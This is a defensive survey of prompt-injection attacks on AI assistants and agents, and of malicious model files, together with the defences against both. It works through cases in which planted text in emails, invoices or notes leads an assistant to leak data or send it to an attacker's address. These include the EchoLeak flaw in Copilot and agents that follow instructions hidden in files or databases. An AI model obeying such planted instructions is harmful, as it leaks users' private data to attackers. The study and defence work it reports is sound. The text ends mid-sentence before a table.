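Responsibility for preventing prompt injection is split between the model's provider and the application's developer. An operating system can refuse a program's request to open a file because separate code checks each request. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no such separate check to keep instructions apart from data. The developer knows which text came from the supplier's email but cannot make the model treat it differently. The provider can train the model to recognise markers around untrusted text, but it relies on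 the developer to put them in the right places. Even then, the model has only learned a tendency to treat marked text differently, which an attacker may overcome. Developers can instead use controls outside the model to limit its permissions and the movement of data, but these controls necessarily depend on the application.

The published evidence gives developers limited help in choosing defences. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 70 attacks and measurements and 50 defences. Researchers had tested 45 of the attacks and measurements on a production service, but only 15 of the defences. Part of the gap may exist because outside researchers can send an attack to a commercial service but cannot retrain its model. With so few defences tested in production, developers often have to try one in their own service to find out whether it works.

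### What the provider and the customer each know

The two parties also have different evidence about an attack. The provider handles requests from many customers, so it may notice the same unusual line in invoices sent to 40 companies in one morning. This is how Anthropic found copying campaigns that no single account would have revealed. But when the model calls a tool with an amount and an account number, the provider may not know whether the tool makes a payment or saves a draft, and it almost certainly does not know whether the account belongs to the supplier.

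The customer can check the bank account on the invoice against its register, and it knows what its tools do. But it sees only its own copy of the invoice, where a different account may look like a normal change of bank.

Combining the evidence could help a great deal. Suppose that one invoice in 10,001 is an attack, so that the odds are 1 to 10,000. The provider's evidence makes an attack 100 times as likely relative to an innocent explanation, and the customer's evidence makes it 200 times as likely. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, then:

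| Evidence | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's alone | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Customer's alone | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| Both | 2 to 1 | 67% |

But to combine the evidence, the customer or the provider has to share it. The customer could send its supplier register to the provider, which would then hold another copy of sensitive business records. The provider could instead tell the customer that a line has appeared in other companies' mail. That would reveal something about those companies, and an attacker with an account could use the same warning to learn which messages the provider had noticed.

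Sometimes the customer does not even have records of its own incident. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that could have let an attacker send stolen mail from the provider's servers, leaving no trace in the customer's monitoring.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported a flaw called EchoLeak to Microsoft. The flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and company files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw from public information, without reproducing the attack. An attacker only had to send the user an email. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, instructions in it could make Copilot include confidential data in its answer in a way that sent the data to an outside server,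 without the user clicking anything.

Copilot could not send mail by itself, so its permissions resembled those of the summariser in the invoice example. The data could still escape because the program that displayed Copilot's answers loaded linked images automatically. A developer who checked only the model's tools would have missed this route.

Several safeguards failed in the same attack. Microsoft's injection classifier did not flag the email as an attack, which was worded like a request to its human recipient. A filter that should have removed outside links from the answer missed some of them. The display program could contact only approved servers, but one of those could pass a request on to an outside address.

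Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Because Microsoft controlled the classifier, the filter and the display program, it could protect every customer of the product at once, which few developers who build on another firm's model could do.

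The repair did not prevent similar flaws in related products. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes two that researchers at the security company Varonis found later. Microsoft patched one in Copilot Personal in January 2026 and disclosed the other, in Copilot's Enterprise Search, that June. Both required the user to click a link, so a repair aimed at incoming email would not necessarily have stopped them. But in the Enterprise Search flaw, as in the original one, an approved Microsoft service passed data to an outside address. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists a further Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in August, though an AI system wrote the summary.

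Other companies had similar problems, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the pattern had already appeared in a dozen products. He traced it to systems that combine access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A developer can prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three, but which one a service can do without depends on its purpose. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside mail in certain contexts. That restriction would suit an assistant that answers questions about internal projects, but it would make the invoice summariser useless.

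### Whether the variety will shrink

Some of this variety may reflect immature engineering. Programmers once had to protect websites one at a time against SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. Database libraries now let programmers send commands and data separately, which prevents most such attacks. Language-model services might also come to share defences as their developers settle on common designs.

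Some evidence supports this view. Many of the obstacles that Sharma and colleagues met, such as missing code, outdated software and incompatible file formats, are ordinary engineering problems. Microsoft (2025) describes several shared defences against indirect injection, including fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out. In July, Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) announced a filter for injected instructions in email, on by default for some customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) explains that the filter works before a message reaches the mailbox, so one filter can protect any assistant that reads the mail there. The filter was still in public preview in August.

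A platform could also remove text that an email program does not display, which would stop the invoice attack in all three services. The attacker would probably then make the line visible. Suppliers do change banks, so a visible notice could look legitimate to both a filter and a person.

A dependable way to separate instructions from data would remove much more of the variety. Reddy and Gujral doubt that the solution to SQL injection will work for prompt injection, because natural language has no strict format that software can check. In its design guidance, Microsoft likewise advises developers to assume indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to limit its effects. These are judgements about current models, and better training or a new design could prove them too pessimistic.

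But even perfect separation would not protect the payment agent. The attacker could leave out the instruction and print a false account number on the invoice. The agent needs the account number as data, so a model that ignored every embedded instruction would still pay the attacker. To prevent this, the company has to check the number against a source the attacker does not control.

Providers can do more where a harm is the same in every service. For example, they can enforce one policy against help with making weapons without knowing what each customer's tools do. Zhou and colleagues describe Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check inputs and outputs against a policy of this kind. In an estimated 3,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak against a prototype. A later version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation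 by 23.7%. The definition of harm is the same for every service, though whether these increases are acceptable still depends on the service.

Better tools should also make conflicts between defences easier to find. But when a service cannot have as much privacy and resistance to evasion as its operators want, they will still have to decide how to balance the two. For the payment agent, a platform could supply all its customers with the same code for rejecting unregistered accounts. Each company would still have to fill the register, keep it accurate and decide who may change it.

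## Which protections have become defaults, and why

Marshall and colleagues hoped that platforms would protect machine-learning services automatically, just as Visual Studio adds protection to compiled code. A few protections in ordinary software have reached almost every program this way, while operators still have to adjust others for each site. Comparing the two kinds helps to explain which protections for AI have become defaults.

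### Protections built into compilers and operating systems

Many attacks on programs written in C and C++ begin with a buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copies in whatever the user sends without checking its length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory. While a function runs, the program keeps the function's local variables in an area of memory called the stack, near the return address, which is the location of the code to run when the function finishes. If the name is long enough to replace the return address, the attacker chooses what runs next.

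A stack canary is a secret random number that sits between a function's local variables and its return address. The compiler adds instructions that put the number there when the function starts and check it before the function returns. An overflow that reaches the return address also changes the canary, so the check fails and the program stops. On 64-bit Linux systems, the canary normally has 56 random bits, so a single guess has about a 1 in 7 × 10¹⁶ chance of being right. But an attacker who can read the canary can still write it back, and an overflow may do harm by changing a neighbouring variable without reaching the canary.

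Researchers published StackGuard, a compiler that added canaries, in 1998. Microsoft added a similar canary option to Visual Studio in 2002, and the developers of GCC, the main compiler on Linux, did the same in 2006. Linux distributors then turned the option on when they compiled their packages, and thousands of programs gained canaries without any change to their source code.

Non-executable memory stops an attacker from running code that arrives as data. The operating system marks each block of memory as executable or not, and marks the stack as data only. If an attacker sends machine code as part of the name and points the return address at it, the processor does not run it. Attackers responded by pointing the return address at code already in memory, such as a library function that starts other programs.

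Address randomisation makes this harder. The operating system loads programs and libraries at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker does not know where the useful function is. If there are 65,536 equally likely positions, a guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. The two protections work best together, because each blocks an easy way round the other.

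Non-executable memory and address randomisation could not become universal immediately, because they broke some older programs. For example, some programs generated machine code as they ran and stored it in memory that the operating system now treated as data. When Microsoft introduced non-executable memory in Windows XP in 2004, it protected only Windows's own programs and services by default on ordinary PCs. Windows Vista likewise randomised the addresses of Windows's own components, but other programs had to opt in. Microsoft later made its development tools set both options by default, so developers could protect a program by recompiling it.

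### Parameterised database queries

Websites send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by putting quotation marks around the name that a visitor types. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types a quotation mark, which ends the text early, followed by more SQL, which can change the command and perhaps retrieve every customer's record.

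When a program looks up a customer by name with a parameterised query, it sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before it uses the name, so the name can only be a value to compare with stored names. The database does not have to look for signs of an attack. A filter that rejected quotation marks would turn away a customer called O'Neill, but a parameterised query handles that name like any other.

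This protection spread slowly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described. By then, most websites depended on databases but few had protected them, and better defaults came only after another decade of breaches. Developers had to change their own code, whereas they could add a canary by recompiling. Web frameworks helped by building the queries themselves, so that the easiest code to write was also safe.

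David C says websites now rarely have SQL injection flaws. That may be too optimistic for software in general, because in 2023 criminals used SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer product, to steal data from thousands of organisations. Most databases still accept commands that a programmer has pasted together, so only developers who use the right tools get the protection by default.

### Five conditions for a default

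These cases suggest five conditions that help a protection to become a default:

1. **A violation has a definition that does not depend on the application.** A changed canary is an error in a game, a browser or a payroll program.
2. **There is one place to enforce the rule.** A few organisations maintain the main compilers, operating systems and database libraries, and each can protect everyone who uses its product.
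3. **The cost is low.** A canary adds only a few instructions to a function.
4. **Developers have to do little.** Recompiling an old program is much easier than rewriting its database queries.
5. **False alarms are rare.** A correct program never changes the canary, so a failed check means that the program has an error, even if an accident triggered it and not an attacker.

These protections rarely raise false alarms because they enforce a clearly defined rule that harmless use does not break. They don't have to decide whether someone is attacking. With no false positives, every alert is correct however rare attacks are, so these protections avoid the base-rate problem of injection detectors.

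Four successes are a small sample, so it helps to look at protections that still need local adjustment. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website and blocks those that resemble known attacks. It works at a single point, and the site's developers don't have to change their code. But it has no built-in information about what each site is for, and a request containing SQL is suspicious on a florist's order form but normal on a programmers' forum. The OWASP Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules for these firewalls, has four "paranoia levels". Higher levels catch more attacks but also block more harmless requests, so operators choose a level and write exceptions for particular pages.

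Mail providers turn on spam filters for everyone, even though people disagree about what counts as spam and the filters make mistakes. Users can tolerate the mistakes because the filter usually moves a message to a folder where they can still find it. Users also correct the filter by marking messages, and company administrators add lists of trusted senders. A detector with no fixed definition of a violation can therefore be a default if its response is mild and users can easily reverse it. A filter that silently deleted the same messages would need far fewer false alarms.

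Differential privacy, the protection Marshall and colleagues had in mind, meets these conditions poorly because it reduces accuracy and leaves each service with choices to make.

### Why SQL injection's remedy does not carry over

David C compared the two kinds of injection in December 2025 because many web-security specialists assumed they were alike. In both, a system treats an attacker's data as an instruction. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a language model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it.

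A database processes commands and values differently, and a parameterised query uses that difference to keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text it receives, whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. Developers can mark the CV as data, and providers can train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay the distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have it. They may make attacks harder but do not guarantee that an attack will fail.

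David C therefore thinks that developers may never prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. They should treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks, rather than treat prompt injection as malicious code to keep out. Developers should then limit what the model can do. If they cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

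No single definition of a prompt-injection violation suits every application. A website should never run a customer's name as a database command, but a user may ask an email assistant to do whatever a colleague's message requests, and the assistant should then follow the instructions in that message. Even perfect tracking of who wrote each sentence would not be enough, because whether the model should follow an instruction also depends on what the user authorised. Without a general rule to enforce, a platform has to rely on detectors that flag hostile-looking text, and their false alarms vary from one service to another.

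David C's argument is about guarantees, so it does not show how often attacks must succeed. A provider could still use training or filtering to reduce the success rate of attacks for all its customers. This protection would be more like a spam filter than a parameterised query, and developers would still have to plan for the attacks it missed.

### Model files that cannot run code

A downloaded model file may run a program on the user's computer, a danger separate from anything the model has learned. A rule against this is easy to state, because a file of parameters doesn't need to run operating-system commands.

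Model files that run malicious code when loaded usually do so through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a simple interpreter follows to rebuild the saved object. Most instructions create something harmless, such as a number or a list. Others import a Python function by name and call it with values from the file. Legitimate files need these instructions too, for example to rebuild a large array of parameters, but an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run as the file loads, before the model has received any input, and the model may then work normally.

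Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both this history and the discovery of malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, including some that steal passwords or give an outsider control of the computer.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a list of its arrays, giving each one's name, dimensions and position in the file, and the rest is numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. As with a parameterised query, a trusted library supplies the code and the file supplies only values. Outside auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues say engineers regard it as secure.

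A safetensors file can still contain a backdoor, because a backdoor created by poisoning consists of ordinary numbers in the model's parameters. The file also cannot fully describe an unusual model, so some repositories supply Python code with it. Users who run that code again risk running something malicious.

Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025 still contained pickle files. Together, the repositories with pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month. But 1.7 billion of those came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have loaded the pickle version.

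Newer repositories use pickle less. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The difference between this figure and that of Kellas and colleagues does not measure a fall over time, because Kellas and colleagues included old repositories and judged formats by file name alone. Even so, the low share among new repositories suggests that safetensors and similar formats have become the normal choice. Some widely downloaded files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM still used pickle.

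### Making the old format safer

Millions of pickle files already exist, so the developers of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning framework, also made loading them safer. A restricted loader reads the same files but accepts only a short list of functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild parameters. It was optional for about two years. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that it would become the default from version 2.6, after warnings that began in version 2.4. The announcement also mentioned an intern at ByteDance who had attacked large training runs by putting malicious code into saved models.

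The restricted loader satisfies most of the five conditions, but it rejects many harmless files. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file used a function outside PyTorch's approved list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. A developer can approve extra functions one at a time but has to decide which are safe. The maintainers of Flair, a library for analysing text, turned the restricted loader off because it rejected their own models. Anyone who loads a Flair model through the library loses the default protection, probably without noticing.

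Kellas and colleagues proposed a finer rule with PickleBall, a tool that analyses a library's source code to find which functions its models need and allows only those. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious files and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, adding less than 3% to loading time. It has to be adjusted to each library, which is much less work than adjusting a defence to each service. But it still rejected about a fifth of the harmless files, which is too many for a default.

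A restricted loader can also have flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a malicious file can run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the restricted loader on. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6, which also made the restricted loader the default, so the people at risk included users who had turned the loader on early.

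In 2023, Microsoft reported that its security testers had hidden malware in a model without using pickle, by misusing a Keras feature that lets a model include its own mathematical expressions. Keras now blocks this feature by default, through a setting called "safe mode". In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined safe mode and other loading methods that developers had advertised as secure, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run code.

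Keras describes a model in JSON, a text format for data. A description that can rebuild a complete model has to name the objects the loader should create, which gives an attacker more to exploit than a list of numbers does, although many people assume JSON is safe. Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed practitioners and found that security-related wording led them to trust these settings despite the flaws. People who trust a default too much may become less careful with files from strangers.

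### Scanning and signing model files

Hugging Face scans every file that users upload. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it checks for known malware, lists the functions that pickle files import, looks for passwords published by mistake and runs scanners from two outside companies. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes scanners as the most widely deployed protection against malicious pickle files. The scans run automatically, but downloaders have to decide what to do about a warning.

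Warnings are common. In the study by Qin and colleagues, Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of the 8,859 pickle files with a published result, or about a third, with "caution" and 21 as "unsafe". The researchers counted all 21 as harmless. They also ran PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, on those 21 files and on 685 others that had no published result. It wrongly flagged 177 of the 706, or 25.1%. Files without a published result may be unusual, so the rate could be lower for ordinary uploads.

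The scanners make these mistakes because they mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it imports, and the same function can be used to rebuild a legitimate model or as part of an attack. Web application firewalls have the same difficulty. Safetensors avoids it because its files cannot contain functions.

Scanners also miss attacks. Machine-learning frameworks unpack several kinds of archive, but Qin and colleagues found that three popular scanners could not examine test files packed in certain ways. One of them, ModelScan, also missed every test file that referred indirectly to a dangerous function.

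Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, show how a published score can hide such gaps. They tested three open-source scanners on 135 groups of artificial files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless:

| Scanner | Groups with a verdict | Malicious groups flagged | Harmless groups flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |

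ModelScan reached a verdict on only half of the groups, though its F1 score on those was perfect. ModelAudit flagged every malicious group but also nearly every harmless one, so its alerts are little help in identifying dangerous files. The harmless files were a hard test because most contained custom instructions that a cautious operator might want to know about.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows the pickle interpreter's steps without running dangerous functions, then analyses how a pickle file uses each function it imports. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. If that rate held for the 9,544 pickle files they found in popular new repositories, DITTO would raise about 67 false alarms. A repository's security team could check those 67 files once, so that each downloader would not have to.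 So far only DITTO's designers have reported this result, and attackers have not had time to adapt to the scanner.

Signing protects against a different attack, in which someone replaces a file. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The downloader's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into a repository can replace a model and its published hash but cannot produce the publisher's signature. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025.

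A platform can check by default that a model's signature is valid, but a valid signature, like a matching hash, does not rule out a backdoor. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, so the downloader has to know whose signature to expect, and each company has to decide which publishers it trusts.

### What the main platforms switch on

Cloud companies and model providers also offer filters for prompts, documents and answers. The table lists the settings in Microsoft's documentation, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* and AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, along with protections from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Companies change these settings often, so each row has a date.

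| Platform | Protection | What it inspects | On by default? | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry, May 2026 | Filter for attacks by the user | User's prompt | Yes | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry, June 2026 | Filter for instructions in documents | Documents and tool responses | No | Microsoft; the customer chooses where to scan |
| Microsoft Foundry, May 2026 | Filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content | Prompts and answers | Yes, at medium severity | Customer |
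| AWS Bedrock, June 2026 | Filter for prompt attacks | Prompts | No | Customer |
| Google Cloud Model Armor, October 2026 | Filter for injections and jailbreaks | Prompts and answers | No | Customer |
| Google Cloud Model Armor, October 2026 | Filter for child sexual abuse material | Prompts and answers | Always on for customers who use Model Armor | Google |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Moderation service for harmful content | Text and images that the developer submits | No | Developer, from the returned scores |
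| Anthropic, 2025 | Injection classifier for models that operate a computer | Screenshots | Yes; developers can ask to opt out | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers, on some models | Prompts and answers, for help with weapons | Yes | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face, September 2025 | File scanning | Every uploaded file | Yes | Hugging Face |

The five conditions fit filters against harms that are the same in almost every service. Examples are Google's filter for child sexual abuse material and Anthropic's filter for help with weapons. The injection filters fit the conditions less well, and most of them are optional.

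In Microsoft's documentation from March 2025, the filter for direct injection was on by default and the filter for indirect injection was off. The defaults listed in May 2026 still covered only direct attacks, which come from the user. If the email company built its service on Foundry with these settings, the platform would not scan incoming messages for instructions aimed at the assistant until a developer turned on the document filter.

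The five conditions may explain the difference. A user's prompt arrives in one known place, but to scan for indirect injection, Foundry has to identify which text came from outside. Documents also contain many harmless instructions, so false alarms are likely. Microsoft's email filter supports this explanation, since it is on by default for some customers and a mail system can already identify which messages came from outside.

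Anthropic uses a classifier by default to protect computer use against indirect injection. If the classifier flags a possible injection in a screenshot, it steers the model to ask the user for confirmation before the next action. A false alarm therefore only briefly interrupts the user. Anthropic acknowledged that this does not suit agents that work without a person present, so developers can ask to have the classifier turned off.

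Agents can lose protection without their developers noticing. In Foundry, an agent inherits its model's settings unless the developer gives it its own set, which replaces the model's settings completely. A developer who creates a new set to add one check therefore has to include the existing checks again. Foundry also scans an agent's tool calls and the tools' responses only if the developer configures it to. The labels can also mislead developers, because Microsoft describes the severity level that flags the most content as the "least restrictive", which seems backwards.

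Microsoft also offers spotlighting, again off by default, which re-encodes outside documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. The encoding turns every three bytes into four characters, so documents become at least a third longer. They therefore cost more to process, and some become too long for the model. Spotlighting does not yet work for Foundry's agents, although they may need it most.

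The platforms leave much of the adjustment to their customers. Google advises starting in a mode that only records suspected violations, measuring false alarms on typical traffic, and then choosing a level for each kind of harm. Microsoft suggests that developers who get too many false alarms record detections without blocking, or exempt trusted sources. Foundry's agents do not support recording without blocking.

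Model Armor judges each prompt and answer separately, so it would miss an attack that is visible only over several turns of a conversation. It also cannot read instructions in an encoding such as Base64, because it does not decode text. Google describes the risk of false alarms at Model Armor's three levels as very low, moderate and high, but gives no rates. Customers have to measure the rates themselves, and the tests of released detectors on unfamiliar text are a reason to do so before turning on blocking.

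A company can also put a filter on its network, where it can cover chatbots from several providers at once. Microsoft sells one as part of Entra, its service for managing accounts and access. The chatbots' developers don't have to change anything, but *Microsoft Entra Global Secure Access* (Müller, 2026) shows that the company's administrators have a lot of work to do. The company needs the right licences and Windows devices under its own management, with Microsoft's software on each of them. It also has to decrypt its employees' web traffic so that the filter can read their prompts.

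A company can also set defaults for its own services. Google lets administrators define "floor settings", the minimum protection that every new or modified Model Armor template must include. No minimum applies until an administrator defines one. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a project's settings take precedence over those of the folder that contains it, so a security team also has to control who can change a project's settings. The team knows much more than Google about what the company's assistants are for. It could require document scanning for every assistant that reads outside mail and leave it off for those that read only the company's own files.

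## Limiting what a deceived model can do

David C advised assuming that an attacker will sometimes deceive a language model, and limiting what the model can then do. This defence does not depend on detecting the attack, so clever wording does not help the attacker get past it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given the text of emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools. Its output is stored in named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without receiving their contents.

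*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes CaMeL, a system that builds on this division. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the system with its designers' own example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could add a line telling any AI system to use a different address.

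The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The model writes this before anyone opens the notes, so the attacker's line cannot add a step.

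CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program. When the quarantined model reads the notes, the attacker's line may well deceive it, in which case the variable "address" will hold the attacker's address. But the quarantined model can only return a value, so it cannot search the mailbox or send anything.

The interpreter also labels every value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels, so "address" carries the label of the notes, which outsiders can edit.

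Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy for sending mail might allow only recipients the user already trusts. The attacker's address fails this check, so the interpreter stops, and the assistant can ask the user what to do.

Without labels or policies, Willison's original design would have sent the document to the attacker. It would have followed the plan the user wanted, but with the wrong address. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw, and Willison agreed.

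A policy that considered only a value's source would also stop the legitimate message, because Bob's real address comes from the notes too and gets the same label. A more useful policy might allow the message if the address is in the company's directory and its owner already has permission to read the document. To write this policy, the developer needs to know how the company shares documents.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

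Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses similar labels. Information-flow control dates from the 1970s and tracks where data in a program came from and where it may go. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a list of permitted readers. If an agent combines x and y to produce z, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

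readers of z = readers of x ∩ readers of y

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

Two general policies use these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Under the second policy, an attacker can still trigger a message, but only to recipients allowed to read the data in it.

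CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance, while FIDES's planner chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data, FIDES hides the untrusted parts in variables and shows the planner the rest. The planner can open a variable if it needs the contents, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and a policy blocks later consequential actions.

Some tasks need only a small piece of information from the hidden text. If a user asks the agent to create a calendar event when an email requests a meeting, the planner needs only a yes or no. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to those two answers, and a developer can allow actions that depend on them. An attacker may still cause the wrong answer, but cannot fit an instruction into a yes or no.

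### Tasks solved and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated agent tasks mentioned earlier. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in four settings, and the researchers paired each task with every attack in the same setting. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and averaged five runs. The bottom two rows show an average weighted by the number of tasks, and the number of attacks that succeeded after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged:

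| | Basic agent | Basic agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (40 tasks) | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel (20) | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking (16) | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages (21) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| All tasks | 82% | 41% | 52% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text stopped most of the attacks. FIDES allowed only 21 with its policies switched off, and the policies stopped the rest. But the protected agent solved only about 52% of the tasks, compared with 82% for the unprotected one. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a later reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

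The zero in the last row also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has no list of the attacks to expect, and would have to mark more fields as untrusted or risk missing one.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it solved the task in only 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%). With the policies off, it solved about twice as many, but a few attacks succeeded.

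They also found that in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user wanted a list of recent transactions. Planning before reading is normally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47 pairings, the user's own plan contained the steps the attacker needed, so only labels and policies could help.

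The one exception came when a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's planner sometimes responded by writing a loop that carried out whatever the file contained, so the file could control the agent even though the planner had never read it.

The October 2026 study by Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without any policies on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents divide the work. Each model faced 949 attacks:

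| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded did so at the boundary between two agents. In a demonstration, one agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent summarised them in a written request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, an instruction hidden in the database reached the third agent's planner, because that agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planner then added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

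Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. After this change, no attack succeeded. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The second channel lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average. *ToolFence* (2026) also reports that CaMeL took much longer than defences that filter text or change the prompt, partly because the model has to write a program for each task.

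### Permissions, confirmations and marked text

A developer can limit what a deceived model can do without building a new kind of agent. Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read the inbox but not to delete messages or change forwarding rules.

An agent can also drop the permissions a task doesn't need. In the Tool Filter defence, the model chooses the tools a request needs before it reads any outside text, and the agent cannot use the others. On AgentDojo, this cut successful attacks from 152 to 20, close to the 21 that FIDES allowed without policies. Tool Filter cannot help when the attacker needs the same tool as the user, so an assistant that has to send an email can still be tricked into sending it to the wrong person.

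Asking the user to confirm an action helps in some of these cases. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, can read files without asking but requests confirmation before making other kinds of tool call. Users who receive many such requests may develop confirmation fatigue and start approving them without reading. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

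Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, since the agent has to ask only when an action would break a policy. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this at Microsoft with OpenAI's o3-mini. An agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Adding labels and policies cut this to 32, and FIDES cut it to 19.

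They then built a successor, PRUDENTIA, whose planner receives the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. The share of tasks each agent completed without any approval was:

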